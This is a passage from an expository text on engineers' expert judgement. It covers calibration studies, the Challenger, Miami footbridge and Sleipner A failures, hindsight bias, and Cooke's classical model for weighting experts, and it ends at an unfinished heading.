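The teams' answers converged when they drew the same fault tree, but not when they only talked to each other. To see why the tree matters, suppose a system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. A team that treats the failures as independent calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. Another team notices that both pumps depend on one power supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts, and gets about 1 in 900. Both teams' arithmetic is correct, but their answers differ by a factor of 11.

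Nobody knew the system's true failure rate, so the exercise couldn't show which team was closest at any stage. Winkler and colleagues point out that people can have "good agreement on the wrong value". A regulator would learn nothing new about the reactor from the final stage, because by then all eight teams were doing the same calculation. The factor of 25 between the teams' estimates was more informative, and a company that hired only one team would not have seen it.

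Repairs are common enough that engineers' estimates of how long they take can be checked against records. In a 1987 comparison with power plants' operating histories, experts' estimates of average repair time were within a factor of four of the recorded average in 11 of 12 cases, and too long in nine. An earlier study, by contrast, found that engineers considerably underestimated how long it took to repair generators. The experts in the 1987 comparison underestimated how much repair times varied from one plant or component to another.

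### Ranges that are too narrow

Testing calibration properly means asking experts for ranges on many questions whose answers are known, but not to them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, did this with ten experts on space systems. He wrote eight questions about the systems' reliability, using data the experts would not have seen, and asked for a 90% range on each. Of the 80 ranges, 35 missed the true value, whereas well-calibrated experts would have missed about eight.

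Cooke also found differences between specialities. He asked eleven experts in the spread of air pollutants to predict 36 measurements, and a statistical test rejected perfect calibration for all eleven. He warned that the test was somewhat harsh because the questions overlapped. In a similar exercise on how particles settle out of the air, three of four experts were well calibrated. Cooke uses results like these to give some experts more weight than others.

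Software estimators do much the same as the space experts. Jørgensen, who reviewed the contests between software experts and models, reports that when estimators say they are 90% sure of a range, the actual effort falls inside it only about 60–70% of the time. He and his colleagues suspect that estimators give narrow ranges partly to look skilled. An estimator who says "between 300 and 900 hours" may be right and still seem less competent than one who says "between 450 and 550".

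People may also give much the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges on general-knowledge questions. One group's ranges should have missed the true answer 2% of the time but missed it 46% of the time. Another group's should have missed 0.2% of the time but missed 40%. A third group, asked for a minimum and a maximum, missed 47%. The Boston experts also seem to have given similar ranges regardless of the confidence level, since their minimum and maximum were often no further apart than their 50% limits.

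Experimental physicists, who calculate their uncertainty carefully, have the same trouble. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed published estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light. In one series of 27 estimates, the correct value fell outside the stated range 11% of the time, when it should have done so only 2% of the time. The physicists had presumably measured the scatter in their results correctly, but their instruments had biases they hadn't thought of, like the device that overstated the clay's strength.

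Extra information can make overconfidence worse. Baecher points to a 1973 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who gave eight experienced horse-race handicappers between 5 and 40 facts about each horse. With more facts they became steadily more confident but, on the whole, no more accurate. The Ballina contestants had data from more than 15 boreholes, far more than engineers have for most small foundations, which might well have made them surer of their answers.

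### Can engineers learn to be calibrated?

Weather forecasters have judged their own uncertainty well. American forecasters have given probabilities of rain since 1965, and Winkler and colleagues report a study of 17,514 such forecasts by professionals in Chicago, whose calibration was nearly perfect. These forecasters had the regular practice and quick feedback that skilled intuition needs, and they also had rewards for doing well.

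Skill at judging one's own uncertainty doesn't carry over easily, even to neighbouring questions. In a 1971 study, weather forecasters assigned probabilities to fixed ranges of temperature and total rainfall for the coming days. Only 27% of the results fell inside their 50% ranges, and 30% fell outside limits that should have excluded only 2%. They did about as badly as members of the public answering questions from an almanac. An engineer with a good record on pile capacity may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging how long a project will take.

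Experience can improve doctors' predictions when they learn patients' outcomes quickly. In one intensive care unit, four groups of physicians judged patients' chances of survival reasonably well, and the most experienced group did best. Nine other physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 new patients, and their estimates were much too high. They may have raised them because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Engineers can be tempted to do the same. An engineer who thinks a wall has a 2% chance of falling may say 10% to get it repaired, and anyone who uses the 10% in a calculation and adds a safety margin will count the caution twice.

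Most studies of training have used students, who answer general-knowledge questions, see how they did, and try again. A perfectly calibrated group would have 50% of the answers inside its 50% ranges, and at most 2% outside its extreme limits:

| Study | Inside the 50% range, before and after | Outside the extreme limits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | 34%, then 44% | 34%, then 19% |
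| Pickhardt and Wallace, first group | 39%, then 49% | 32%, then 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, second group | 30%, then 45% | 46%, then 24% |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 32%, then 37% | 41%, then 40% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, first method | 23%, then 38% | 39%, then 12% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, second method | 16%, then 48% | 50%, then 6% |

Training helped in nearly every case, sometimes a great deal. It worked better on the middle of the range than on the extremes, which matter most to engineers and where even the best group still missed three times as often as it should have. These results also do not show that practising on almanac questions improves an engineer's ranges for clay. Scientists and engineers who took almanac tests before a study of American reactor safety showed the usual overconfidence, which suggests that they needed the practice as much as the students did.

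An easier remedy is to list reasons the estimate could be wrong. In a 1980 experiment, people listed reasons for and against their answers, and their calibration improved, almost entirely because of the reasons against. Before settling on a range for the Ballina footing, an engineer could spend a few minutes writing down what would make it weaker than expected, such as the gap around it, a strength test known to read high, or a formula meant for another shape.

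Baecher plotted 65 of his own probability judgements against what happened and found that he was overconfident, as events were less predictable than his figures implied. He tells engineers that they can learn calibration, though "it takes time and belief".

Practice can't do much to improve predictions of rare failures, since an engineer who looks after 50 dams for 30 years will probably never see one fail. Baecher advises never asking experts directly for the probability of a rare event.

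## What do engineering disasters show about judgement?

Most engineers never see a structure they designed fail, so they learn about failure mainly from reports on other people's structures. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had a fear they couldn't quantify. On a footbridge project in Florida, one firm's assurance was accepted in place of an independent check. The designers of the Norwegian platform Sleipner A accepted a computer result that they could have shown to be wrong with a line of arithmetic.

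### Challenger: a fear without numbers

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them for NASA as stacks of steel segments, and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze each joint tighter. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, by up to 1.3 mm. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol didn't think the opening would cause serious trouble. By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint opened.

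The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony about the evening of 27 January 1986, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's launch. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from that flight and found grease as black as coal between the rings, which meant hot gas had got past the first one. He compared sealing the joint with cold, stiff rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A delay in sealing could be dangerous, because Thiokol's tests suggested that the second ring would seal if needed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, but had little chance of doing so after 330 milliseconds.

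Others on a conference call that evening asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, pointed to two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. Someone also noted that gas had got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so cold couldn't be the whole explanation.

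Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off it for thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again against launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation and advised launching. A joint in the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

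Lund testified that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly. That night the company's staff tried to show that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that any proof that cold made the joints fail would have been wrong, "because five of them didn't fail". The two boosters had six such joints, and only one leaked.

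NASA's numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy whether the 30°F tests had used a real joint, and he said they had used a test device. The forecast temperature was also below 30°F.

Boisjoly's task only partly met the conditions for reliable intuition. The cue was physical, and he could inspect the rings after each flight. But he had seen only one flight at 53°F and none colder, so he couldn't have learned to recognise a joint that was about to fail in the cold. Still, a mechanism, laboratory tests and one observation all supported his judgement, which made it better than a hunch. The managers had no more practice than he did, because all their successful launches had been in warmer weather.

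### Normalisation of deviance

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed managers for the decision. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who went through the original records in the National Archives, concluded that they had made a mistake while following the rules. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises her explanation, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. A group sees a design do something it should not and treats this as a sign of danger. It then analyses the problem, decides that the risk is acceptable, and uses that decision as the starting point for the next one.

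The process began in November 1981, when the second shuttle flight came back with 1.3 mm burned off one O-ring. The designers had expected no erosion. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that protected the rings, and flights continued. In 1984 Marshall accepted possible erosion of up to 2.3 mm because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in the laboratory. Later tests raised the laboratory limit to 3.2 mm. Mulloy told the Commission that this was about two and a half times the worst erosion found in any joint between segments.

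A safety factor allows for uncertainty about a load that the designers expect. Nobody had designed the rings to burn, so this was not a safety factor, and the erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint. In April 1985 a ring in a different kind of joint, at the nozzle, lost 4.3 mm to erosion, although the latest calculated maximum was 1.8 mm.

Vaughan explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Flights without damage followed flights with damage, which suggested that each repair had worked. The cold spell of January 1985 seemed too unusual to happen again. Once every flight came back with at least one eroded ring, erosion seemed normal, partly because the engineers had adopted a new procedure that they knew made erosion more likely. They accepted this because the procedure pushed the rings into the right position.

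Vaughan also explains that NASA had kept a rule from the Apollo years requiring rigorous quantitative analysis for a launch recommendation. Engineers used hunches freely in the laboratory but could not rely on them in a launch review. The rule protected astronauts from wishful thinking by people who wanted to launch, but on the night before the Challenger launch it worked against people who wanted to wait. Vaughan thinks engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, even though they would never have been enough to justify one.

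The engineers also had trouble getting better numbers. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and from then on nobody could delay the schedule to run tests while the existing data indicated the boosters were safe. Boisjoly said he had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

Vaughan's research also shows that the engineers who objected that night had repeatedly recommended launches despite the damage, so a division between wise engineers and reckless managers is too simple. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued against the launch, but in December he had asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system while his own company was still looking for a solution. Vaughan says that some engineers favoured launching and that the Commission called only the opponents to testify. Boisjoly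 testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol made a statement in favour. Both accounts could be true if the supporters kept quiet.

Vaughan points out that the managers could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40–50°F, so they probably believed their own argument. While Thiokol was off the line for half an hour, Marshall's top decision maker was listing the people to call to cancel the launch.

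Her account helps explain why so many people went along with the decision, but it doesn't clear the managers. Mulloy had waived, six times in a row, a formal launch restriction that NASA had imposed because of the ring damage. Late that night he spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about ships that might not recover the boosters in bad weather, but didn't mention the argument about the O-rings.

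### What the flight record would have shown

On the conference call people compared a cold flight with a warm one, and both had let gas past a ring. The Rogers Commission found that the managers had considered only flights with damage. Those seven flights had temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The pattern appears when the flights without damage are included (the count leaves out the nozzle joints):

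| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. The Commission concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between cold and damage, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one.

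Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, went further in *Visual Explanations* (1997), arguing that the engineers had the evidence they needed but displayed it badly. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte's graph used temperatures the engineers didn't have that night, mixed the temperature of the rings on past flights with the forecast air temperature, and tracked the wrong kind of damage.

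The reply is fair to the engineers, who had a few hours to prepare their charts. It is less convincing as a defence of the analysis by NASA and Thiokol, which had had a year since the coldest flight to collect the temperatures.

Even the full record doesn't show that Challenger would be lost. All seven damaged flights came back safely, and the forecast temperature was 27 degrees lower than any in the table. In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic leak, and got at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Such estimates depend heavily on the curve that statisticians extend beyond the data. But with a graph of all the flights, Boisjoly could at least have answered the point about the damaged warm flight, which had made his argument look inconsistent.

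### The Florida footbridge: cracks and reassurance

The engineers of a footbridge at Florida International University in Miami had a number that was reason enough to stop the work. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the bridge to cross an eight-lane road, with a concrete deck and a concrete canopy joined by a single row of upright and sloping members. The main span was 53 m long and weighed about 860 tonnes. At its north end, a sloping member, member 11, pushed against the deck, and the joint there had to stop the foot of the member from sliding off the end of the bridge.

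The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) that the load on that joint was nearly twice what FIGG had calculated, and that FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength. If a designer believes a joint is 1.5 times as strong as it needs to be, but the load is twice what they calculated, the joint has only 0.75 times the strength it needs and fails, even if the designer got its strength right.

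Another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design independently, but it didn't check the joints or the separate stages of construction. The reviewer knew he should have checked them but said there wasn't enough time or money. The NTSB found that the firm wasn't qualified for the work.

On 24 February 2018, workers were removing the temporary supports under the new span when they heard a loud crack. Inspectors then found cracks in the joint. On 10 March, contractors moved the span into place over the road and released two steel rods inside member 11 that had compressed the concrete during the move. The cracks then grew to more than 16 mm wide, over 40 times the limit of about 0.4 mm that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

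On 12 March the builder, MCM, sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were rather large and of concern. FIGG replied the next morning that it did not see a safety issue, and said so again that afternoon. On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's engineer of record, who was responsible for the design, went to look at the cracks himself. According to the inspectors, he told a meeting afterwards that the cracks looked more significant than in the photographs. His presentation to the same meeting still said there was no safety concern.

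FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. The cracks had grown after the crew released them, so FIGG reasoned that tightening them would return the bridge to its earlier condition. Going back a step is often a sensible rule of thumb, but the joint had kept cracking since the release, and tightening the rods couldn't undo the damage. The two rods, at about 127 tonnes each, also pressed the foot of member 11 harder along the deck, in the direction the joint was giving way. FIGG didn't count the retightening as a change to the design, so no independent engineer checked it. The bridge collapsed at 1.46 pm, just after the crew had finished. The road below was open, and a worker and five people in vehicles died.

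FIGG told the builder that it had "evaluated this further". Even a careful evaluation would have missed the problem if it started from the forces in the original design. Someone who recalculated the forces from scratch might have found that they were wrong.

Several people with less authority had doubts. The inspectors recommended monitoring the cracks, and at the meeting they asked for a review of the repair plan before work began. The firm that tightened the rods asked whether FIGG needed to analyse the bridge first. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed that the cracks were not a safety issue. The inspectors' minutes record that FIGG gave an assurance of safety, while FIGG's minutes record that nobody expressed concern. The apparent agreement rested on the opinion of the firm that had made the mistake.

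Intuition was poorly suited to judging these cracks. Engineers see many cracks and most are harmless, so experience teaches them not to be alarmed. Few had seen a cracked joint in a concrete truss of this kind, and the only clear feedback was the collapse. Applying the simple limit on crack width would have given a better answer than the expert's judgement. Following the limit would have meant closing the road, which the contractors had already done five days earlier to move the span. The NTSB criticised the builder, the designer, the inspectors, the university and the state for not stopping work and closing the road.

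### Sleipner A: a computer model that nobody checked by hand

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger to test it. The crew heard a loud bang, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody died, but the base imploded on the way down and hit the seabed hard enough to register as a magnitude 3 earthquake.

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cylinders, each 12 m across, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Where three cylinders met, they left a roughly triangular gap, called a tricell, which filled with seawater. The tricell's walls had to keep that water out of the dry cylinders.

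The designers calculated the forces with a finite element model, a computer program that divides a structure into small blocks, in this case 23,000, and solves for the forces in each. Statoil, the oil company that had ordered the platform, investigated the loss. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the model's shear forces, which tend to slide one slice of a wall past the next, were only 53% of the correct values in the critical area.

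An engineer can estimate this shear by hand. Take a strip of wall one metre high, with water on one side and air on the other, held at both ends. The ends must share the push of the water equally:

shear at each end = water pressure × span / 2

Water pressure rises by about 10 kPa with each metre of depth. According to an excerpt from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the wall failed when the water was 65 m deep, where the pressure is about 650 kPa. If the wall spans 4 m, the shear at each end is 650 × 4/2, or 1,300 kilonewtons per metre of wall. A model with Sleipner's error would give about 690 kilonewtons. The estimate doesn't depend on the wall's thickness or stiffness, so an engineer could have made it before the computer model existed.

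A program can get such a simple force wrong because finite element models usually balance forces only approximately, as NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, explains. The error shrinks as the blocks get smaller, but an engineer who doesn't check may not know they are too large. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), which sets the tricell wall as an exercise, recommends estimating the forces by hand wherever possible.

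A hand check would have exposed the wrong shear force and could well have prevented the loss of the platform. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the wall had no stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear, because the computer model had underestimated the load. A designer who knew the true shear would probably have added them. Tests indicated that the tricell could have withstood about 20 m more water if the stirrups had continued further up the wall, or if the bars in the corners had been about half a metre longer. However, Statoil concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the corners of the tricells needed a separate analysis that the designers hadn't done. The steel bars there were also unsuitable.

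SINTEF's excerpt also reports that a more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 m, close to the actual 65 m. This is a Class C prediction, since the analysts already knew where and when the wall had failed, but it shows that better modelling could have found the problem.

Nobody at Sleipner seems to have overruled an engineer's misgivings. The design team trusted the model, and Statoil found that few people had independently evaluated the model's results. The company had built eleven platforms of this type, and all had survived. That experience couldn't have taught the designers to notice a calculated shear force that was half what it should have been, because a platform's survival doesn't show how much spare strength it has. They needed Peck's "sense of proportion", which engineers can get from simple calculations without having seen a platform sink. In a SINTEF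 paper on the accident, Ivar Holand (1997) draws a similar lesson and wants engineering courses to put more weight on basic structural mechanics.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, disagrees that the designers made a mistake. After studying internal reports and interviewing former engineers, he concluded, "There was NO ERROR!" In his view, the team did its job as well as possible by the standards of the time, and its design passed the company's quality checks. He thinks investigators found a "fundamental error" because they started from a sunken platform and looked for a mistake, while lawyers wanted to establish who should pay.

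Wackers is right that the work probably seemed sound to the people doing it, but the claim that there was no error goes too far. The forces on the wall didn't balance, and anyone could have shown this before the platform sank.

### What the disasters leave out

NASA managers missed the effect of cold because they looked only at flights with damage. Readers of accident reports can make a similar mistake, because they see only the warnings that came before a disaster.

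Suppose that 1,000 structures are under construction and five have a serious flaw. Inspectors raise an alarm at four of the five, and also at 10% of the sound ones, or about 100. If all five flawed structures collapse, investigators will find that four had warnings and ask why nobody listened. But only about one in 26 of the warnings engineers received was correct. A warning that unreliable may still justify closing a road for a day, but probably not demolishing the structure. Accident reports cover only the structures that collapsed, so they leave out the 100 false alarms.

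Challenger shows how easily a good warning can disappear from the record. If the chance of a catastrophic leak was 13%, the shuttle would have come back safely about seven times out of eight, and Boisjoly's objection would then have looked like a false alarm, although just as well founded. The managers would also have had a safe launch well below 53°F to cite the next time someone worried about the cold. Feynman called NASA's reliance on earlier escapes "a kind of Russian roulette".

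Launches that NASA cancelled are no more informative. Vaughan reports that managers and engineers had stopped launches many times before, but nobody can say how many of those launches would have ended badly, just as nobody learns whether a wall would have fallen once an engineer has propped it up.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events. Those who knew how an event had ended judged that outcome more likely than those who didn't, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them. The same can happen to investigators and to witnesses, who remember their doubts in light of what followed. Vaughan tried to correct for this by reconstructing NASA's decisions in the order people made them.

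Documents written before an accident are therefore better evidence than later testimony. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that without a team to fix the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". The builder's email about the Florida cracks also dates from before the collapse, so neither engineer had the benefit of hindsight. But a fair test of warnings would also count every other worried memo about the shuttle, which had 60 million components, and check how many described problems that led to trouble.

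In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses. They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional space project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the project succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one who had failed. This supports part of Vaughan's account, because it suggests that people treat a lucky escape as a success even without pressure from a schedule or a boss. But judging a fictional manager is easier than deciding whether to stop a real launch, and the study doesn't show how often engineers' own warnings are right.

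Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Causal relationships and measures associated with structural and maritime incidents* examines a number of incidents at sea, from the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland platform in 1980, which killed 123 people, to less serious cases. A set of incidents, unlike a single disaster, can show which causes recur. But it leaves out platforms where engineers made the same choices and nothing went wrong.

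The shuttle's flight record comes closer to a fair sample than any of these. NASA recovered the boosters and inspected the O-rings after its launches, so the record includes the flights without damage as well as the seven with it. Including the undamaged flights makes the effect of cold visible. A comparable record for the Florida bridge would list every concrete bridge with cracks over some width, what engineers said about each, and what happened next.

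## How is expert judgement turned into probabilities?

Baecher advises never asking an expert directly for the probability of a rare event, but rare events are what dam owners most need to know about. American agencies once managed dams largely without such probabilities. An engineer checked whether a dam met a standard and, if it did, called it safe. According to the *Tri Agency Risk Review Final Report* (2020), a dam whose failure might kill one person typically had to meet the same requirements as one whose failure might kill thousands. After several dams failed in the 1970s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency encouraged federal owners to manage dams by risk, which combines the probability of a failure with its consequences.

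An owner who can afford to repair only one of two dams needs probabilities to compare their risks, because the words "safe" and "unsafe" are not enough. Suppose the first dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and its failure would kill two people. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and its failure would kill 500. The expected deaths are 0.002 and 0.05 a year, so the owner should repair the second dam, although it is less likely to fail.

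Other fields need probabilities from experts because measurements are missing. Earthquake engineers design nuclear plants for shaking so rare that a few centuries of records may not include it. CNWRA, a research centre working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expected experts to supply probabilities for how water would move through the rock around a nuclear waste store long after it closed.

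A probability based on expert judgement is a degree of belief. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the idea in the twentieth century, explained it through bets. An engineer who gives a 1% probability that a drain is blocked should be equally happy with a chance to win a prize if the drain is blocked and a chance to win the same prize by drawing the only black ball from a bag of 100.

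### From phrases to numbers

Many engineers would rather say "very unlikely" than "1%", so dam engineers often convert phrases into numbers with a table. Vick and two Norwegian colleagues used a five-step scale in 1997 to analyse three rockfill dams. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams, has used a longer one:

| Phrase | Vick and colleagues | Bureau of Reclamation |
|---|---|---|
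| Virtually impossible | 1% | 0.1% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 1% |
| Unlikely | not used | 10% |
| Completely uncertain, or neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | not used | 90% |
| Very likely | 90% | 99% |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 99.9% |

The scales differ by a factor of ten for "very unlikely", and the difference grows when engineers multiply probabilities along an event tree. If a failure needs three steps and the engineers call each one very unlikely, the dam's estimated chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 on Vick's scale and 1 in a million on the Bureau's.

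People also attach their own numbers to such phrases. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the deputy head of the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1967 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Robert Newman asked 188 people to put numbers on phrases, and the median for "very unlikely" was about 10%. If an engineer uses the phrase in that sense and an analyst converts it with the Bureau's table, the resulting probability will be ten times too low. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes something common.

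A table avoids these problems only if engineers see it before they choose a phrase, and then they are really choosing a number. The steps are still coarse, because an engineer who thinks the chance is 3% has to pick 1% or 10%. A table also cannot show whether events the engineer rates at 1% happen 1% of the time.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, who tested the space experts, designed a method that checks experts before using their numbers. He calls it the classical model, because it scores experts with a test from classical statistics. It works like this:

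1. The analyst writes the questions that matter, plus a set of seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or soon will.
2. Each expert answers every question with three numbers: a low one with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well the true answers to the seed questions fit the expert's ranges.
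4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
6. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.
7. Software tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions.

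The three numbers divide the possible answers into four slots. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares of true answers in the slots should be close to p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the actual shares are s and there are N seed questions, the mismatch is

mismatch = 2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by luck. It comes from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For information, the analyst takes the span of all the experts' answers, extends it by 10% at each end, and finds the share r of that span in each of the expert's slots:

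information = sum of p ln(p/r)

Suppose three experts have answered ten seed questions and now predict how many centimetres a new embankment will settle. For simplicity, assume their ranges on the seed questions had the same proportions as their ranges for the embankment. Their settlement predictions run from 20 to 120 cm, so the extended span is 10 to 130 cm.

| | Bold | Cautious | Well-calibrated |
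|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high answers (cm) | 112, 116, 120 | 20, 60, 100 | 40, 60, 80 |
| True answers to seed questions in each slot | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 1, 4, 5, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Information score | 2.18 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Product | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Weight, if the cut-off excludes only the bold expert | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The bold expert is three times as informative as the well-calibrated one, but has a calibration score nearly 400 times lower. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. Information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts with similar calibration, such as the cautious and well-calibrated experts here.

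The weighted combination has low, middle and high values of 29, 60 and 94 cm. Equal weights would give 26, 74 and 119 cm, because a third of the probability would still lie around the bold expert's 116 cm.

The cautious expert's calibration score is high because the test is small. None of the ten true answers fell outside the cautious ranges, but a perfectly calibrated expert would get the same result 35% of the time, so ten questions are too few to reveal the excess caution. The same pattern over fifty questions would lower the score to 0.015.

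Experts might try to get more weight by stating ranges they don't believe. Cooke proved that, over many questions, experts get the highest expected weight by giving their real beliefs. The method has a cut-off because the proof requires one.

### Does weighting by performance work?

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collected 45 early studies on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. It scored each combination of expert judgements on the seed questions by multiplying calibration by information. Performance weights beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 studies. In 15 others, the method gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights came out ahead in only one study.

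The latest data come from 49 better-documented studies since 2006, covering 530 experts and 580 seed questions (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). About three-quarters of the experts failed a test that only about 5% of well-calibrated experts would fail. In an earlier version of the analysis, 133 of 516 experts passed, although most panels had at least one who did (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*).

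The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this kind of comparison favours performance weights, because the same seed questions are used both to set the weights and to judge the result. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, and would do at least that well by luck about 21% of the time. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that other researchers repeated this kind of test and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not in 40.

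Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights, and give an example. One expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives the correct combined probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80%, who now gets four times the other's weight. The combined probability of the missing tail is then only 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the test always shifts weight towards the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

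Cooke's group instead sets the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tests them on the other 20%, for every possible split. On this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and later, with more studies, in 42 of 49. But Clemen was right that the original comparison overstated the method's advantage. In the 33 studies, the typical score for performance weights was 3.4 times that for equal weights on the questions used to set them, and 1.4 times on the others.

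The remaining advantage comes from narrower ranges. On new questions, equal weights had the better average calibration score in the 49 studies, 0.54 against 0.43. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is a concern. A dam owner who fears surprises more than wide ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights, which are also much easier to explain.

With ten seed questions, a 20% test set has only two questions. Cooke and colleagues therefore took another approach and tested whether some experts really are better than others. They shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, a thousand times per study. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a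 fifth of the panels.

This is strong evidence that some experts consistently do better than others on seed questions. It cannot show that they do better on the questions that matter, since those usually have no known answers. Cooke's group also did most of this validation work, and many of the 49 panels judged topics far from engineering, such as grants to enrol children in health insurance.

The data also show that the method of averaging matters. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider nearly impossible. Averaging their distributions keeps both ranges plausible. Averaging the experts' middle answers produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as averaging them with the best performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe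 the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a reduction of 39%.

### A Dutch dike ring

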